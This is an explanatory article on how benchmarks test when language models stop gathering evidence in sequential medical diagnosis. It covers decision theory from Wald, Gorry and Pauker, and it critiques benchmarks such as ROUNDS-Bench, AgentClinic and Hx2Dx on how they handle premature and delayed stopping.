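# Testing when a model stops gathering evidence in sequential diagnosis

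## What it means to have enough evidence for a diagnosis

In sequential diagnosis, evidence arrives step by step and the diagnostician chooses when to commit to an answer. A physician starts with a complaint and a few facts, asks questions, orders tests based on what they have learned so far, and at some point names a disease. Most medical exams for language models leave out the choice of when to commit, because the model receives the whole case at once and only has to answer. In the past few years, researchers have built tests in which the model has to obtain the evidence itself. These tests can also measure whether the model stops when it has enough evidence.

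*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical consultation, taken from a case in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A 29-year-old woman is in hospital with a sore throat and swelling and bleeding around a tonsil. Antimicrobial drugs have not helped. The diagnostician asks broad questions, then narrower ones, and the answers make cancer likely. The diagnostician then orders imaging, followed by a biopsy and specialist studies, and only then makes the final diagnosis.

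The diagnostician could have stopped at any of these points. After the opening, an abscess is a fair guess. After the history, the diagnostician could fairly say "probably a tumour", but nobody could choose a treatment based on that. Once the biopsy has established the diagnosis, asking about recent travel adds nothing.

### How a test consultation works

The test uses a doctor model, which is the language model being tested, and a simulated patient, a program (usually another language model) that answers from a case record the doctor model cannot see. A turn is one question or request and its answer. On each turn, the doctor model either asks for more information or commits to a diagnosis. Most tests limit the number of turns. If the doctor model commits before the limit, this is called doctor-initiated termination. If it is still asking at the limit, the tester requires it to give a diagnosis,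 called a forced diagnosis.

*CLIMB* (Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) follows this pattern. The doctor model receives a list of candidate diseases, the patient's age and sex, and a few of the findings, and may then ask up to 20 questions. The simulated patient has the full list of findings but not the names of the diseases. The researchers screened several models for the patient role and chose one that answered from the record without inventing findings or revealing the diagnosis.

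The simulated patient can also spoil an evaluation subtly, by giving away which lines of inquiry to drop. In pilot studies by Nori and colleagues, the program holding the case file replied "Not Available" whenever the published case did not mention a requested medical test. The diagnostician could infer from these replies which lines of inquiry the real physicians had not pursued. The researchers changed the program to return invented results that fit the rest of the case.

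To measure how much accuracy a model loses when it has to ask for evidence, testers compare its score with a full-information baseline, which is the same model's score on the same cases when it receives the whole record at once. Among the patients with a single condition in one of the two case collections that Kesmen and colleagues used, Gemini-3.8-Flash gave exactly the right answer in 76% of cases with the full record and in 22% when it had to ask. Such a gap does not measure only whether the model stopped too soon, because the model may also have asked the wrong questions or misread answers that it received in pieces.

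### Stopping too early and stopping too late

Stopping prematurely means committing to a diagnosis before there is enough evidence for it. The woman with the bleeding throat might get another course of antibiotics while a tumour grows. The harm can last, because physicians tend to stop looking once a diagnosis is on the chart, and the next physician starts from that diagnosis.

A delayed stop is the opposite error, in which the diagnostician keeps asking or waiting after the evidence is sufficient. The patient may then face more needles, radiation, biopsies that can cause complications, bills, and days without treatment. Needless tests also produce false alarms, which lead to more tests. Nori and colleagues use money as a stand-in for most of these burdens.

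Accuracy is a poor measure of whether a model stopped gathering evidence at the right time. A model that guesses a common disease after two questions will often be right, while one that has every decisive finding may still name the wrong disease. To distinguish stopping errors from lucky guesses and misread evidence, a tester needs an independent criterion for when the evidence became sufficient. One such criterion is the sufficiency boundary, the first turn at which only one candidate diagnosis is left.

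Physicians call stopping too early premature closure, and they have studied it for decades. *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (Graber and colleagues, 2005) defines it as failing to go on considering reasonable alternatives after reaching an initial diagnosis. The study collected 100 diagnostic errors from autopsies, quality reviews and voluntary reports. Ninety involved injury, and 33 patients died. Seven were nobody's fault. In the other 93, Graber and colleagues found 548 contributing factors, nearly six per case, some in the organisation of care and some in the physician's thinking. Premature closure was the most common single cause. Lack of knowledge was uncommon, which is a reason to doubt that a high score on a medical knowledge exam protects a language model from the same mistake.

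In 2003, the emergency physician Pat Croskerry described a closely related bias, satisfaction of search, in a catalogue of biases that affect diagnosis. The physician stops searching after finding one condition and so misses a second. Kesmen and colleagues cite it as a recognised source of missed coexisting conditions.

Malpractice files also show that physicians stop gathering evidence too early. In *Missed and delayed diagnoses in the ambulatory setting*, a study of closed claims, the most common breakdown was a failure to order an appropriate test, in 100 of 181 cases. But both studies begin with known failures, so neither measures how often physicians stop too early. A reviewer who knows how a case ended can also easily see where the physician should have gone on. AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, warns of this hindsight bias and reports typical estimates of 10–15%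 for diagnostic errors of all kinds. A patient who had six unnecessary scans and a correct diagnosis is unlikely to appear in either set of files, so they provide very little evidence of how often physicians stop too late.

### The classical theory of stopping

Statisticians had a theory of when to stop gathering evidence before anyone applied it to patients. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) describes how to choose between two hypotheses when observations come in one at a time. After each observation, the statistician computes a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of everything seen so far if hypothesis 1 is true divided by its probability if hypothesis 0 is true. The test ends in favour of hypothesis 1 if the ratio rises above an upper limit, and in favour of hypothesis 0 if it falls below a lower limit. Otherwise, the statistician takes another observation.

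The limits follow from the error rates the statistician will accept. If α is the chance of rejecting hypothesis 0 when it is true, and β is the chance of rejecting hypothesis 1 when it is true, the limits are roughly (1 − β)/α and β/(1 − α). For a 5% error rate in each direction, they are 19 and 1/19. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true.

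Wald's rule does not fix the number of observations in advance. The test ends quickly after a run of clear results and takes longer when results are mixed. But the rule covers only two hypotheses and one kind of observation, while a physician has to consider dozens of diseases, tests with very different prices, and mistakes that vary widely in seriousness.

In the MIT doctoral thesis *A System for Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, Gorry (1967) put those differences into a computer program. Gorry and Barnett (1968) presented the approach to medical readers in *Sequential Diagnosis by Computer*. The program stores the probability of each disease, the probability of each finding given each disease, the cost of each test, and a loss for each way of mistaking one disease for another. These losses need not be symmetrical. In a commentary on *Sequential Diagnosis by Computer*, Borst (1999) mentions a loss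 of 1,000,000 for calling a malignant tumour benign and 100,000 for the reverse.

After every finding the program updates the disease probabilities by Bayes' rule. It then works out the expected loss of stopping at once:

L = the smallest value, over all diagnoses d, of Σ P(disease) × loss(d, disease)

The value of a test is the amount by which it can be expected to reduce that loss:

value of test = L now − Σ P(result) × L after that result

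A test is worth ordering when this value exceeds its cost. When no remaining test is worth ordering, the program stops and gives the diagnosis with the lowest expected loss, which need not be the most probable one. In one of Gorry's simulated bone tumour cases, the program chose a tumour with probability 0.24 over one with probability 0.76 because missing the less likely tumour was much worse.

*Problem-Solving Strategies in a System for Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (Gorry, 1967) describes a system with a "generator" that simulates a patient. It picks a disease at random, draws findings to match, and answers the diagnostic program's requests for test results.

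### A worked example

To illustrate the rule, a hypothetical patient has either disease A, with probability 0.70, or disease B, with probability 0.30. A wrong diagnosis carries a loss of 100 on some agreed scale. A test gives the right answer 90% of the time, whichever disease the patient has.

Without the test, the best diagnosis is A, which is wrong three times in ten, so stopping now has an expected loss of 30. If 100 such patients take the test, 63 of the 70 with disease A get a result favouring A, and 27 of the 30 with disease B get a result favouring B. The other 10 patients get a misleading result, so a physician who follows the test makes 10 mistakes, for an expected loss of 10. The test is therefore worth up to 20, the amount by which it reduces the expected loss.

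Suppose the result favours A. Of the 66 patients with that result, 63 have A, so the probability of A is now 0.955. If a second, independent test favoured B, the two results would cancel, the probability of A would return to 0.70, and A would still be the best diagnosis. The physician will name A whatever the second test shows, so that test has no value by itself.

Suppose instead that the first result favours B. Of the 34 patients with that result, 27 have B and 7 have A, so naming B now has an expected loss of 20.6. One more test lowers this to 10, so the test is worth up to 10.6.

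| Results so far | Probability of A | Best diagnosis | Expected loss of stopping | Value of one more test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | A | 30 | 20 |
| One favouring A | 0.955 | A | 4.5 | 0 |
| One favouring B | 0.206 | B | 20.6 | 10.6 |
| Two favouring B | 0.028 | B | 2.8 | 0 |

When each test costs 5, a physician who applies the rule stops after the first test if the result favours A, but orders at least one more if it favours B. The right number of tests therefore depends on the results and can't be fixed in advance.

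The calculation assumes that the second test errs independently of the first. If something unusual about the patient caused a wrong blood test result, repeating the test will probably give another wrong result. Repeating a question to a simulated patient that answers from a fixed record has the same problem.

Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, apply the same reasoning to treatment. They derive two probabilities of disease. Below the testing threshold the physician should withhold treatment without testing, and above the test-treatment threshold the physician should treat without testing. A test makes sense only in between. Let G be the gain from treating a patient who has the disease, H the harm from treating one who does not, T the burden of the test, s the share of diseased patients with a positive result, and f the share of healthy patients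 with a positive result. Then:

testing threshold = (f × H + T) / (f × H + s × G)

test-treatment threshold = ((1 − f) × H − T) / ((1 − f) × H + (1 − s) × G)

In the invented case the choice is between treating for A and treating for B, so G and H are both 100. With s at 0.9, f at 0.1 and a testing penalty of 5, the thresholds for the probability of A are 0.15 and 0.85. The starting probability of 0.70 lies between them, as does the probability of 0.206 after a result favouring B, but the probability of 0.955 after a result favouring A lies outside. If wrongly treating for A were three times as harmful, the thresholds would move to 0.29 and 0.95, so the certainty needed depends on the harm a mistake would do, even when the evidence is the same.

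Mungan's *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* finds that these thresholds are flawed because they assume a test result is either positive or negative. Many tests return a number or a grade, and the best cut-off depends on how likely the disease was before the test. Ignoring this dependence leads physicians to test too little.

### Looking more than one test ahead

Valuing one test at a time can also end a consultation too soon. For the earlier patient whose first result favoured A, a second test on its own was worth nothing. A doctor could instead plan to test again, stop if the result favours A, and test a third time if it favours B. The second result will favour B in about 14% of such patients, returning the probability of A to 0.70, where a test is worth 20. The plan is therefore worth 0.136 × 20, or about 2.7, and takes 1.136 tests on average, so it is worthwhile if each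 test costs less than 2.4. With no cap on the number of tests, that limit rises to about 2.9.

With these numbers, the mistake adds little loss compared with the 100 for a wrong diagnosis. With a loss of 2 per test, the physician who stops after the first result faces an expected loss of 4.5, while the plan with no cap has an expected total loss of about 3.3, including tests. The mistake can matter far more when the loss per test is small and a wrong diagnosis is very harmful, and Gorry's results include such a case.

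Gorry mostly had the program look only one test ahead because the number of possible paths grows so fast. With ten diseases and twenty tests, looking five tests ahead means examining almost a million decision points. He tried the one-step version on nine real cases of congenital heart disease, with 35 candidate conditions. He set the penalty at 1 for each test and 100,000 for each misdiagnosis. Starting from the results of seven tests, the program ordered an average of 5.8 more, compared with 33 for a complete work-up. Gorry judged its diagnoses comparable on the whole to those it reached with every finding.

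The individual cases are less reassuring. In one, the program stopped with a probability of only 0.69 on its leading diagnosis and an expected loss of about 31,000, although the complete set of tests would have cost 33. In another, the patient had a transposition of the great arteries. The program gave that condition a probability of 0.20 when it had all the findings, but no more than 0.01 when it chose its own tests and stopped by its own rule. It also stopped early on simulated bone tumours after Gorry assigned a very high loss to missing one type. It diagnosed that type every time, after five tests or fewer, while its probabilities were still spread over several tumours. Gorry attributed this to the program not considering sequences of tests, when no single test was likely to change the expected loss by much.

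Gorry also considered how to grade a diagnostician who decides when to stop. He rejected accuracy alone because the tests needed for a small final gain in accuracy can cost more than the mistakes they prevent. He also rejected the expected loss at the moment of stopping because it depends on the diagnostician's own probabilities, so anyone who felt certain on little evidence would score well. He preferred to add the cost of the tests to the loss from the actual mistake, to "judge the act rather than the intent". This required an agreed loss for each mistake, which he lacked for heart disease and bone tumours, so he compared his program's diagnoses with those of earlier programs instead. Testers of language models usually lack the probabilities as well as the agreed losses. They see a list of questions and a final diagnosis, and need another way to tell whether the model stopped at the right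 point.

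## ROUNDS-Bench: the model ends the consultation or is stopped after ten turns

A simple way to test stopping is to let the doctor model end the consultation itself, with a turn limit in case it never does. ROUNDS-Bench, a May 2026 test described in *Active Evidence-Seeking and Diagnostic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhan, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), works this way. Fifteen models each diagnosed the same 468 cases twice, once from the whole record and once by requesting it piece by piece over at most ten turns. Two other benchmarks have similar names. *ROUNDS* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) supplies the evidence in a fixed order and tests whether outside advice changes a model's diagnosis. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) turns 1,387 board-exam questions into dialogues between doctor and patient.

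### The cases and the simulated patient

Four collections contribute 108 to 126 cases each. MedQA and MedMCQA contain medical exam questions, while MedFound and MedCaseReasoning contain longer clinical records and published case reports. Zhan and colleagues kept only questions whose answer is a disease, and balanced the set so that each of six areas of medicine has 78 cases.

A language model, DeepSeek-v3, rewrote every case under six headings: patient information, chief complaint, history of the present illness, past medical history, physical examination, and auxiliary examination (blood tests, scans and other investigations). The model had to leave out the diagnosis and write "None" where the source gave no information. A separate program then checked each record for missing sections and invented details.

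Another language model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, plays the patient. At turn 0, when the doctor model opens with a general question such as "What brings you in today?", the simulated patient reveals the patient information and the chief complaint. The other four sections stay hidden.

From then on, the doctor model takes one action per turn and gives a short reason for it. It can request the history of the present illness, the past medical history, the physical examination, or one named test, or it can give its final diagnosis. A request for one of the three sections returns the whole section word for word, while a request for a test returns only that test's result. A catch-all request such as "Tell me everything" returns nothing.

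These rules make history-taking much easier than it is in a clinic. A physician has to think to ask about recent travel or a new medicine, but in every ROUNDS-Bench case the same three requests reveal everything except the test results. The doctor model mainly has to decide which tests to order and when to stop.

If the record does not contain a requested test, the simulated patient replies that the test has not been performed yet, and the request still uses up a turn. Nori and colleagues abandoned a similar reply because it gave away clues. In ROUNDS-Bench it could also affect when the doctor model stops, because several such replies in a row might signal that little remains to be found. A physician with a real patient would get no such signal.

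One record shows how much can depend on continuing to gather evidence. At turn 0, the doctor model is told only that a 44-year-old man has had chills and pain in his knees and hips for three days, after several days of dry cough and headache. These symptoms suggest an infection. The history adds treatment with an antibiotic and an anti-inflammatory drug a week earlier, and the examination adds a temperature of 38.5 °C and a pulse of 113. Influenza would be a reasonable guess at this point. But blood tests show a very high level of troponin, a protein that injured heart muscle releases. A CT scan finds no obstructed coronary arteries, and an MRI shows swelling of the heart muscle and inflammation of the sac around it.

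Ten turns may not be enough to see this whole record. It contains three sections of history and examination, four imaging studies, a set of blood tests, an electrocardiogram, a heart catheterisation and a biopsy. If each item needs its own request and the blood tests count as one, the total is 11 requests. A good diagnostician would not need them all, but the full-information baseline for such a case includes more evidence than any doctor model could have collected in ten turns.

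The biopsy entry gives the number of tissue samples but not the pathologist's findings, perhaps because DeepSeek-v3 had to remove anything that would reveal the diagnosis. Even the complete record might therefore not be enough to identify the precise disease. The checks covered omitted and invented information, but not whether each record still contained enough information to determine the diagnosis.

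### The two endings

The doctor model can end the consultation (doctor-initiated termination) by writing a set marker followed by its diagnosis and three pieces of supporting evidence. Zhan and colleagues take this as the moment when the model judges the evidence sufficient. If the consultation reaches ten turns first, the simulated patient gives no more information and the doctor model has to make a diagnosis.

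Zhan and colleagues set the ten-turn limit to stop a model from asking endlessly without moving towards a diagnosis, and to make the judgement of when to stop part of the evaluation. They also say it imitates the limited time and resources of a clinic. The instructions already forbid the doctor model to repeat a request, so the limit mainly matters for models that break this rule or keep ordering new tests.

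The instructions also make it harder to interpret a voluntary ending. They tell the doctor model that it has ten turns, that it should order tests only when necessary, and that it should give a diagnosis "when confident", without specifying how confident. Endings counted as doctor-initiated termination can therefore have different causes. A model that gives a diagnosis on the third turn may be overconfident, or it may be following the advice to limit tests. By the ninth turn, it may have found the decisive evidence or may be guessing before its turns run out.

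The doctor model cannot abstain. It has to name a disease even if it has learned nothing decisive, although it can choose a broad one.

### Scoring the diagnosis and its evidence

DeepSeek-v3 grades each diagnosis from 0 to 2. A diagnosis that matches the reference answer, including the disease subtype, gets 2. A diagnosis in the right disease family gets 1 if it is too vague or names the wrong subtype. For example, "meningitis" gets 1 if the answer is viral meningitis. Anything else gets 0. The main accuracy figure is the share of cases that score 2, so a partly correct diagnosis counts as a failure.

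The evidence-quality score applies to the three findings that the doctor model cites. The grader first checks that each finding appears in what the simulated patient actually released during that consultation. It then scores the set:

- 2 if all three findings are genuine and clearly support the diagnosis
- 1 if only one or two hold up, or if their link to the diagnosis is weak
- 0 if the findings are invented, contradict the record or have no bearing on the diagnosis

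A model's evidence quality is the share of its cases that score 2. Zhan and colleagues combine this with accuracy in a third measure:

fully supported accuracy = number of cases with diagnosis score 2 and evidence score 2 / number of all cases

The combined measure is useful because a model can score high on each of the other two without often being right for good reasons, since its correct diagnoses and its well-supported diagnoses may come from different cases.

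A model can get a full evidence score without having enough evidence to stop. Suppose it ends the consultation with the 44-year-old man after the physical examination and diagnoses influenza, citing his fever, cough and chills. All three findings are in the record and consistent with influenza, so they could receive full marks even though the model stopped before finding any damage to the heart. To justify stopping, the evidence must also make other diagnoses unlikely, and three findings picked by the model itself may not do that.

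Delay also does not affect the evidence score. Two models that cite the same three findings receive the same score, even if one cites them after five turns and the other after ten.

### Results for fifteen models

When the models had to request the evidence, their accuracy averaged 12.75 percentage points below the full-information baseline. Evidence quality fell by 24.36 points. The table gives the figures for nine of the models, all released in 2024 or 2025 and since followed by newer ones.

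| Model | Accuracy with the whole record (%) | Accuracy when requesting evidence (%) | Evidence quality when requesting evidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.2 | 49.4 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 59.4 | 48.3 | 51.3 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 59.2 | 46.2 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57.7 | 45.1 | 52.1 |
| Baichuan-M1-14B | 53.4 | 44.9 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.4 | 39.5 | 45.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 53.4 | 33.9 | 31.7 |
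| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 47.0 | 23.3 | 16.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.5 | 36.5 | 44.0 |

Baichuan-M1-14B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B were equally accurate when given the whole record, but when they had to request the evidence, the best scored 11 points higher than the worst. Accuracy on whole records is therefore a poor predictor of which of the three would do best in a consultation.

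The two DeepSeek-R1-Distill models in the table learned to reason step by step from a larger model's outputs. Zhan and colleagues suggest that such training improves reasoning about supplied facts without teaching a model what to ask next. That may be right, but the models could also have received these scores because they tended to stop after two or three turns or had trouble following the required format.

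The text and the results table disagree in two places. The text gives DeepSeek-v3's evidence quality as 54.30%, the highest of all, but the table gives 50.2%, which is lower than Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. Either way, DeepSeek-v3's evidence score is higher than its accuracy score. The text also gives DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's fall of 19.5 points as the largest, but in the table the 14B version fell by 23.7 points.

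The claim about DeepSeek-v3 needs extra caution because DeepSeek-v3 also prepared the case records and graded the answers. The grading was blinded to which model had written each answer, but DeepSeek-v3 could still have given higher scores to wording like its own. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that grading by clinicians would strengthen their conclusions.

They also use the gap between accuracy and evidence quality to estimate how often a model was right without adequate support. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the gap is 49.4% minus 42.5%, so they conclude that about 7% of its cases had a correct but poorly supported diagnosis, but this is a minimum. Gemini 2.5 Pro diagnosed 231 of 468 cases correctly and received full evidence marks in 199. At least 32 correct diagnoses therefore lacked full support, and the number is higher if any of the 199 cases had a wrong diagnosis. Fully supported accuracy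 would give the exact figure, but Zhan and colleagues report it only in a bar chart.

Some of the fall in evidence quality follows from the rules. A model that sees the whole record can cite any finding in it, but in a consultation it can cite only findings it has already uncovered, and citing anything else counts as inventing evidence. A model will therefore lose marks if it orders too few tests, orders the wrong ones or runs out of turns.

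Zhan and colleagues also looked at the cases that models diagnosed correctly from the whole record but not in the consultation. In many of these cases, the consultation diagnosis was completely wrong rather than partly correct. The researchers take this as a sign that models do not become more cautious when information is incomplete. But the models had no option to abstain, which would have been the most cautious response.

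### Why the fall in accuracy does not isolate stopping

Zhan and colleagues associate the lower scores with premature closure and inefficient questioning, but they do not report how many turns the models took, what share of diagnoses were forced, or any separate score for stopping. Early stopping could explain very little of the fall if nearly all the consultations ran to ten turns, but much more if most ended after three or four. *MeDxAgent* (2026), which tests a diagnostic system of several cooperating agents, does report such a figure, with 3,932 of 4,421 consultations (88.9%) running to the limit of 20 turns.

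The methods and discussion sections of the ROUNDS-Bench paper are also hard to reconcile on this point. According to the methods, the ten-turn limit already makes deciding when to stop part of the evaluation, but in the discussion Zhan and colleagues list stopping criteria as something future evaluations could add. The limit does give stopping some influence on the score, since a model that wastes its turns has to diagnose without the evidence it needed, but the score doesn't separate this effect from everything else that affects accuracy.

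The 44-year-old man's case can illustrate the problem. Suppose three models all diagnose his heart condition correctly from the whole record, and all get it wrong in a consultation:

- The first reads the history and the examination, diagnoses influenza and stops.
- The second concentrates on his painful joints. It orders an X-ray of the knee, a scan of the hip and other tests that are not in the record, until it runs out of turns and has to guess.
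- The third obtains the troponin result and the MRI scan, attributes both to a severe infection, and diagnoses pneumonia.

Only the first model stopped too early. The second needed to choose better tests, and the third had the evidence but misread it. All three score 0 for accuracy, so they lower the average equally.

A delayed stop may not lower the average. A fourth model could have all the evidence it needs by the sixth turn, order four more tests, and then give the correct diagnosis. It would get full marks, although a real patient would have had four unnecessary tests.

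The size of the fall also depends on the baseline. *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 333 cases written with clinicians. There, too, the doctor model can end the consultation or continue for up to 32 turns. But the single-turn version used for comparison provides only intake information, such as the complaint, the history and current medicines. GPT-5.4 scored 12.9 points higher in consultations than in the single-turn version, while DeepSeek-v4-pro fell from 63.9% to 29.4%. A consultation can provide evidence missing from the intake information, so a model can gain from it even if it stops too soon. The ROUNDS-Bench baseline already includes all the evidence, so a model that stops too soon can only end up with less.

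For every KlinikeBench case, clinicians also listed the questions and actions that a proper assessment requires, which provides a check on evidence that does not depend on what the model chooses to cite. Claude Opus 5 gave the right diagnosis in 90.7% of cases but completed all the required actions in only 44.1%. Some of the correct diagnoses may have been premature, but a missed action does not necessarily mean that, because the actions available in KlinikeBench include referrals as well as tests, and a doctor can know the diagnosis before making a referral.

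Measuring how much of the record each model uncovers helps to separate poor gathering from poor interpretation. In *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough*, Long, Bao and Wei (2026) measured this in consultations of up to 16 turns. On skin diseases, GPT-5 uncovered 54.9% of the findings and was right in 75.0% of cases, while the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B uncovered 71.9% and was right in 20.0%. Qwen2.5-7B's main weakness was evidently interpretation, since it was right in only 37.5% of these cases even when it had all the evidence.

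GPT-5's lower coverage is harder to judge, because it might have stopped as soon as it had enough evidence, or stopped earlier and guessed well. On rare diseases, it uncovered 42.7% of the findings and was right in 37.0% of cases, compared with 75.0% when it had the whole record. The missing evidence probably mattered here, but we can't tell from these figures whether GPT-5 ended the consultations too soon or spent its turns on the wrong questions.

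*Hx2Dx* (Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues, 2026) also lets the model end the consultation or stops it at a limit, here 50 turns, and holds the evidence constant. Seven models first diagnosed 1,000 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and scored between 24.8 and 36.5 points lower than when they diagnosed from the whole record. These losses are not directly comparable with those in ROUNDS-Bench because partly correct diagnoses count as successes.

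The researchers then removed the diagnoses from the consultations of the most accurate model, GLM 5.3 Flash, and had all the models diagnose from these transcripts. Llama 4 Scout's accuracy rose from 23.6% in its own consultations to 48.0%, not far below its 57.9% with the whole record. Most of the accuracy it had lost in its own consultations was therefore due to the evidence it gathered. GPT-6 Luna improved less, from 47.4% to 56.3%, and remained far below its 83.9% with the whole record. GLM 5.3 Flash, though the best of the seven models at gathering evidence, had still missed a great deal of evidence that GPT-6 Luna could have used.

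This experiment separates gathering evidence from interpreting it, but it does not separate choosing questions from deciding when to stop, because GLM 5.3 Flash made both decisions in every transcript. If a transcript lacks a decisive test, GLM 5.3 Flash may have failed to identify the test, or it may have ended the consultation before ordering it.

Ravenda and colleagues also found that, for most models, consultations that ended in a wrong diagnosis were slightly longer and included slightly more tests than those that ended in a correct one. One might expect the opposite if premature stopping were the main cause of error. GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 3 27B both used nearly all of their 50 turns, yet their accuracy differed by about 22 points. The researchers conclude that the failures did not result from too little investigation.

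That is good evidence against the idea that models fail simply because they ask too few questions. Models could still be stopping too soon on difficult cases, which need more evidence. A model might stop correctly after 15 turns on an easy case and too soon after 25 on a hard one, so the longer consultation would end in the wrong diagnosis.

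## AgentClinic and the effect of the turn limit

ROUNDS-Bench ends a consultation after ten turns, while other tests allow 20 or 50. The limit can change a model's score a great deal. *AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2024) tried five limits in a simulated clinic and found that accuracy was highest at 20 turns and lower with fewer or more. Many later tests reuse AgentClinic's prompts and default limit, so these choices now affect results for models developed after 2024.

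### The consultation and the 20-turn default

AgentClinic has four agents. The doctor agent is the doctor model, and the patient agent is the simulated patient. A measurement agent returns the results of tests and examinations that the doctor model requests. At the end, a moderator agent decides whether the diagnosis and the reference answer describe the same disease. Some cases come from medical licensing exams, and others are from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and include images.

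The doctor model can take up to 20 turns by default. It can end the consultation earlier by writing "DIAGNOSIS READY" and naming a disease. Its instructions state the limit and include a running count of the questions it has asked.

The version of *AgentClinic* published in *npj Digital Medicine* (2026) has a doctor model that can use clinical tools. Other researchers still use the older format. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks, runs AgentClinic with the same 20-turn default and the same closing phrase. Kesmen and colleagues adapted AgentClinic's doctor and patient prompts for CLIMB, also with 20 questions.

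### Accuracy at five turn limits

Schmidgall and colleagues varied only the number of turns allowed:

| Turn limit | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 25 | 38 | 52 | 48 | 43 |

The AgentClinic paper does not name the model used in this experiment, but 52% is also GPT-4's score in the paper's main results, with a 95% confidence interval of 44% to 58%.

AgentClinic attributes the low scores at 10 and 15 turns partly to consultations in which the doctor model gave no diagnosis, perhaps because it did not have enough information. The 25% score at ten turns therefore reflects both wrong and missing diagnoses. If the test had required an answer, as ROUNDS-Bench does, lucky guesses would probably have replaced some of the missing diagnoses, and the fall would have looked smaller.

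AgentClinic suggests that the growing transcript probably caused the lower scores at 25 and 30 turns, because language models can have difficulty with long inputs. The evidence for this is weaker. The score at 25 turns is well inside the confidence interval for 20 turns, and the score at 30 is only just outside it, so chance could account for much of the decline.

The announced limit may also have contributed, because a model that knows it has 30 questions may ask different ones from the beginning. If the higher limit only allowed more time, it could affect only the consultations still going at turn 20. To lower accuracy by nine points, the extra turns would have to have changed correct diagnoses to incorrect ones in at least nine of every 100 consultations. That is possible if most consultations ran past turn 20. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing how many turns each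 consultation used.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. *MedKGI* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) built consultations from exam cases according to AgentClinic's settings. Using its diagnostic system, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, reached 69.8% accuracy in an average of 9.1 turns. This result is not directly comparable with AgentClinic's because the system and the simulated patient differ. Even so, the fact that 20 turns was the best of five limits for one model in 2024 is little reason to think it is the best limit for current models.

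### What an inquiry loop looks like

A turn limit guards against inquiry loops, in which the doctor model keeps asking, often repeating itself, without moving towards a diagnosis.

Suppose a patient has chest pain. The doctor model asks whether the pain spreads, and the patient says no. Two turns later it asks whether he feels anything in his arm or shoulder, and after that whether the pain ever "travels". The wording differs each time, so a program that looks for identical questions would miss the repetition. The later answers add nothing, and the model is still undecided between a heart attack and a strained muscle. It has not asked about the long flight he took last week, which would have suggested a blood clot in the lung.

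Wang and colleagues give two reasons for this behaviour: the models have no explicit method for choosing the next question, and they lose track of the evidence as redundant material accumulates in a long transcript. The second reason resembles Schmidgall and colleagues' explanation for the losses at 25 and 30 turns.

A model that fixates on an early hypothesis can also get stuck in a loop without repeating a question. Kesmen and colleagues found that models keep asking about the diagnosis suggested by the opening findings. Each question may be new and medically sensible, but none would reveal a different disease.

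The simulated patient may also contribute. If the case record does not contain an answer, the patient can only reply that it does not know, and the doctor model may then rephrase the question. Scoring accuracy alone does not penalize repeated questions.

Information theory offers a way to describe the problem precisely. Wang and colleagues measure the uncertainty about the diagnosis as entropy:

H(D) = −Σ P(disease) × log P(disease)

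The information gain of a question is like Gorry's value of a test, but it measures the expected reduction in entropy instead of the expected reduction in loss.

With four equally likely diseases, the uncertainty is 2 bits. If two of the diseases always cause a rash and the other two never do, asking about a rash leaves two candidates, or 1 bit of uncertainty, so the gain is 1 bit. Asking about the rash again, or about a fever that all four diseases cause, gains nothing. In an inquiry loop, the model keeps asking questions whose gain is close to zero.

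### Ways to break a loop

A turn limit stops any model that keeps repeating the same requests, but only after the model has wasted its remaining turns. The limit also ends consultations that were still making progress. Testers can forbid repeated requests, as the ROUNDS-Bench instructions do, but a model may still repeat a request or rephrase it.

MedKGI tries to detect the loop as it happens. At each turn, the doctor model lists possible diagnoses, and the system looks them up in a medical knowledge graph, which links diseases to their symptoms. The system then favours questions about the symptoms with the highest information gain. It also keeps a structured record of the findings so that the model does not have to recover them from the whole conversation.

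The consultation ends at 20 turns, when the doctor model has to give a diagnosis. It can end earlier if the list stays the same for a set number of turns. The system then prompts the model to look for evidence that could refute its current hypothesis, and if no symptom could do that, the model gives its final diagnosis.

The search for refuting evidence matters because a list can stay unchanged either when the evidence has settled the matter or when the last few questions were useless. But the search depends on what is already on the list. If a blood clot in the lung was never listed, the model may have no reason to ask about the flight, and it could stop with a stable list of wrong diagnoses. The rule can also miss a model that keeps switching between two lists, since neither stays unchanged for long.

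Wang and colleagues report a 30% average improvement in dialogue efficiency, with fewer turns than competing methods. Their method combines the stopping rule with the knowledge graph, the choice of questions and the structured record, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the stopping rule alone.

Another approach is to let the model repeat itself and deduct marks afterwards. *AIPatient Arena* (Niu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models in consultations of limited length, based on the hospital records of 437 patients. An AI evaluator looked for a predefined set of faults and lowered the score for each one it found. Repetition was the most common fault in the models' questioning, but scores for questioning skill ranged from 4.43 out of 5 for HuatuoGPT-o1 to 4.99 for GPT-5.5, so it lowered even the lowest-scoring model's mark only slightly.

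A model can also score high for questioning without asking what it needed to. GPT-5.5 failed to cover the patient's past medical history in about 93% of consultations, and its score for information coverage was only 2.48. When turns are limited, repeating a question leaves one fewer turn for a new question, but a model can also leave large gaps without repeating anything.

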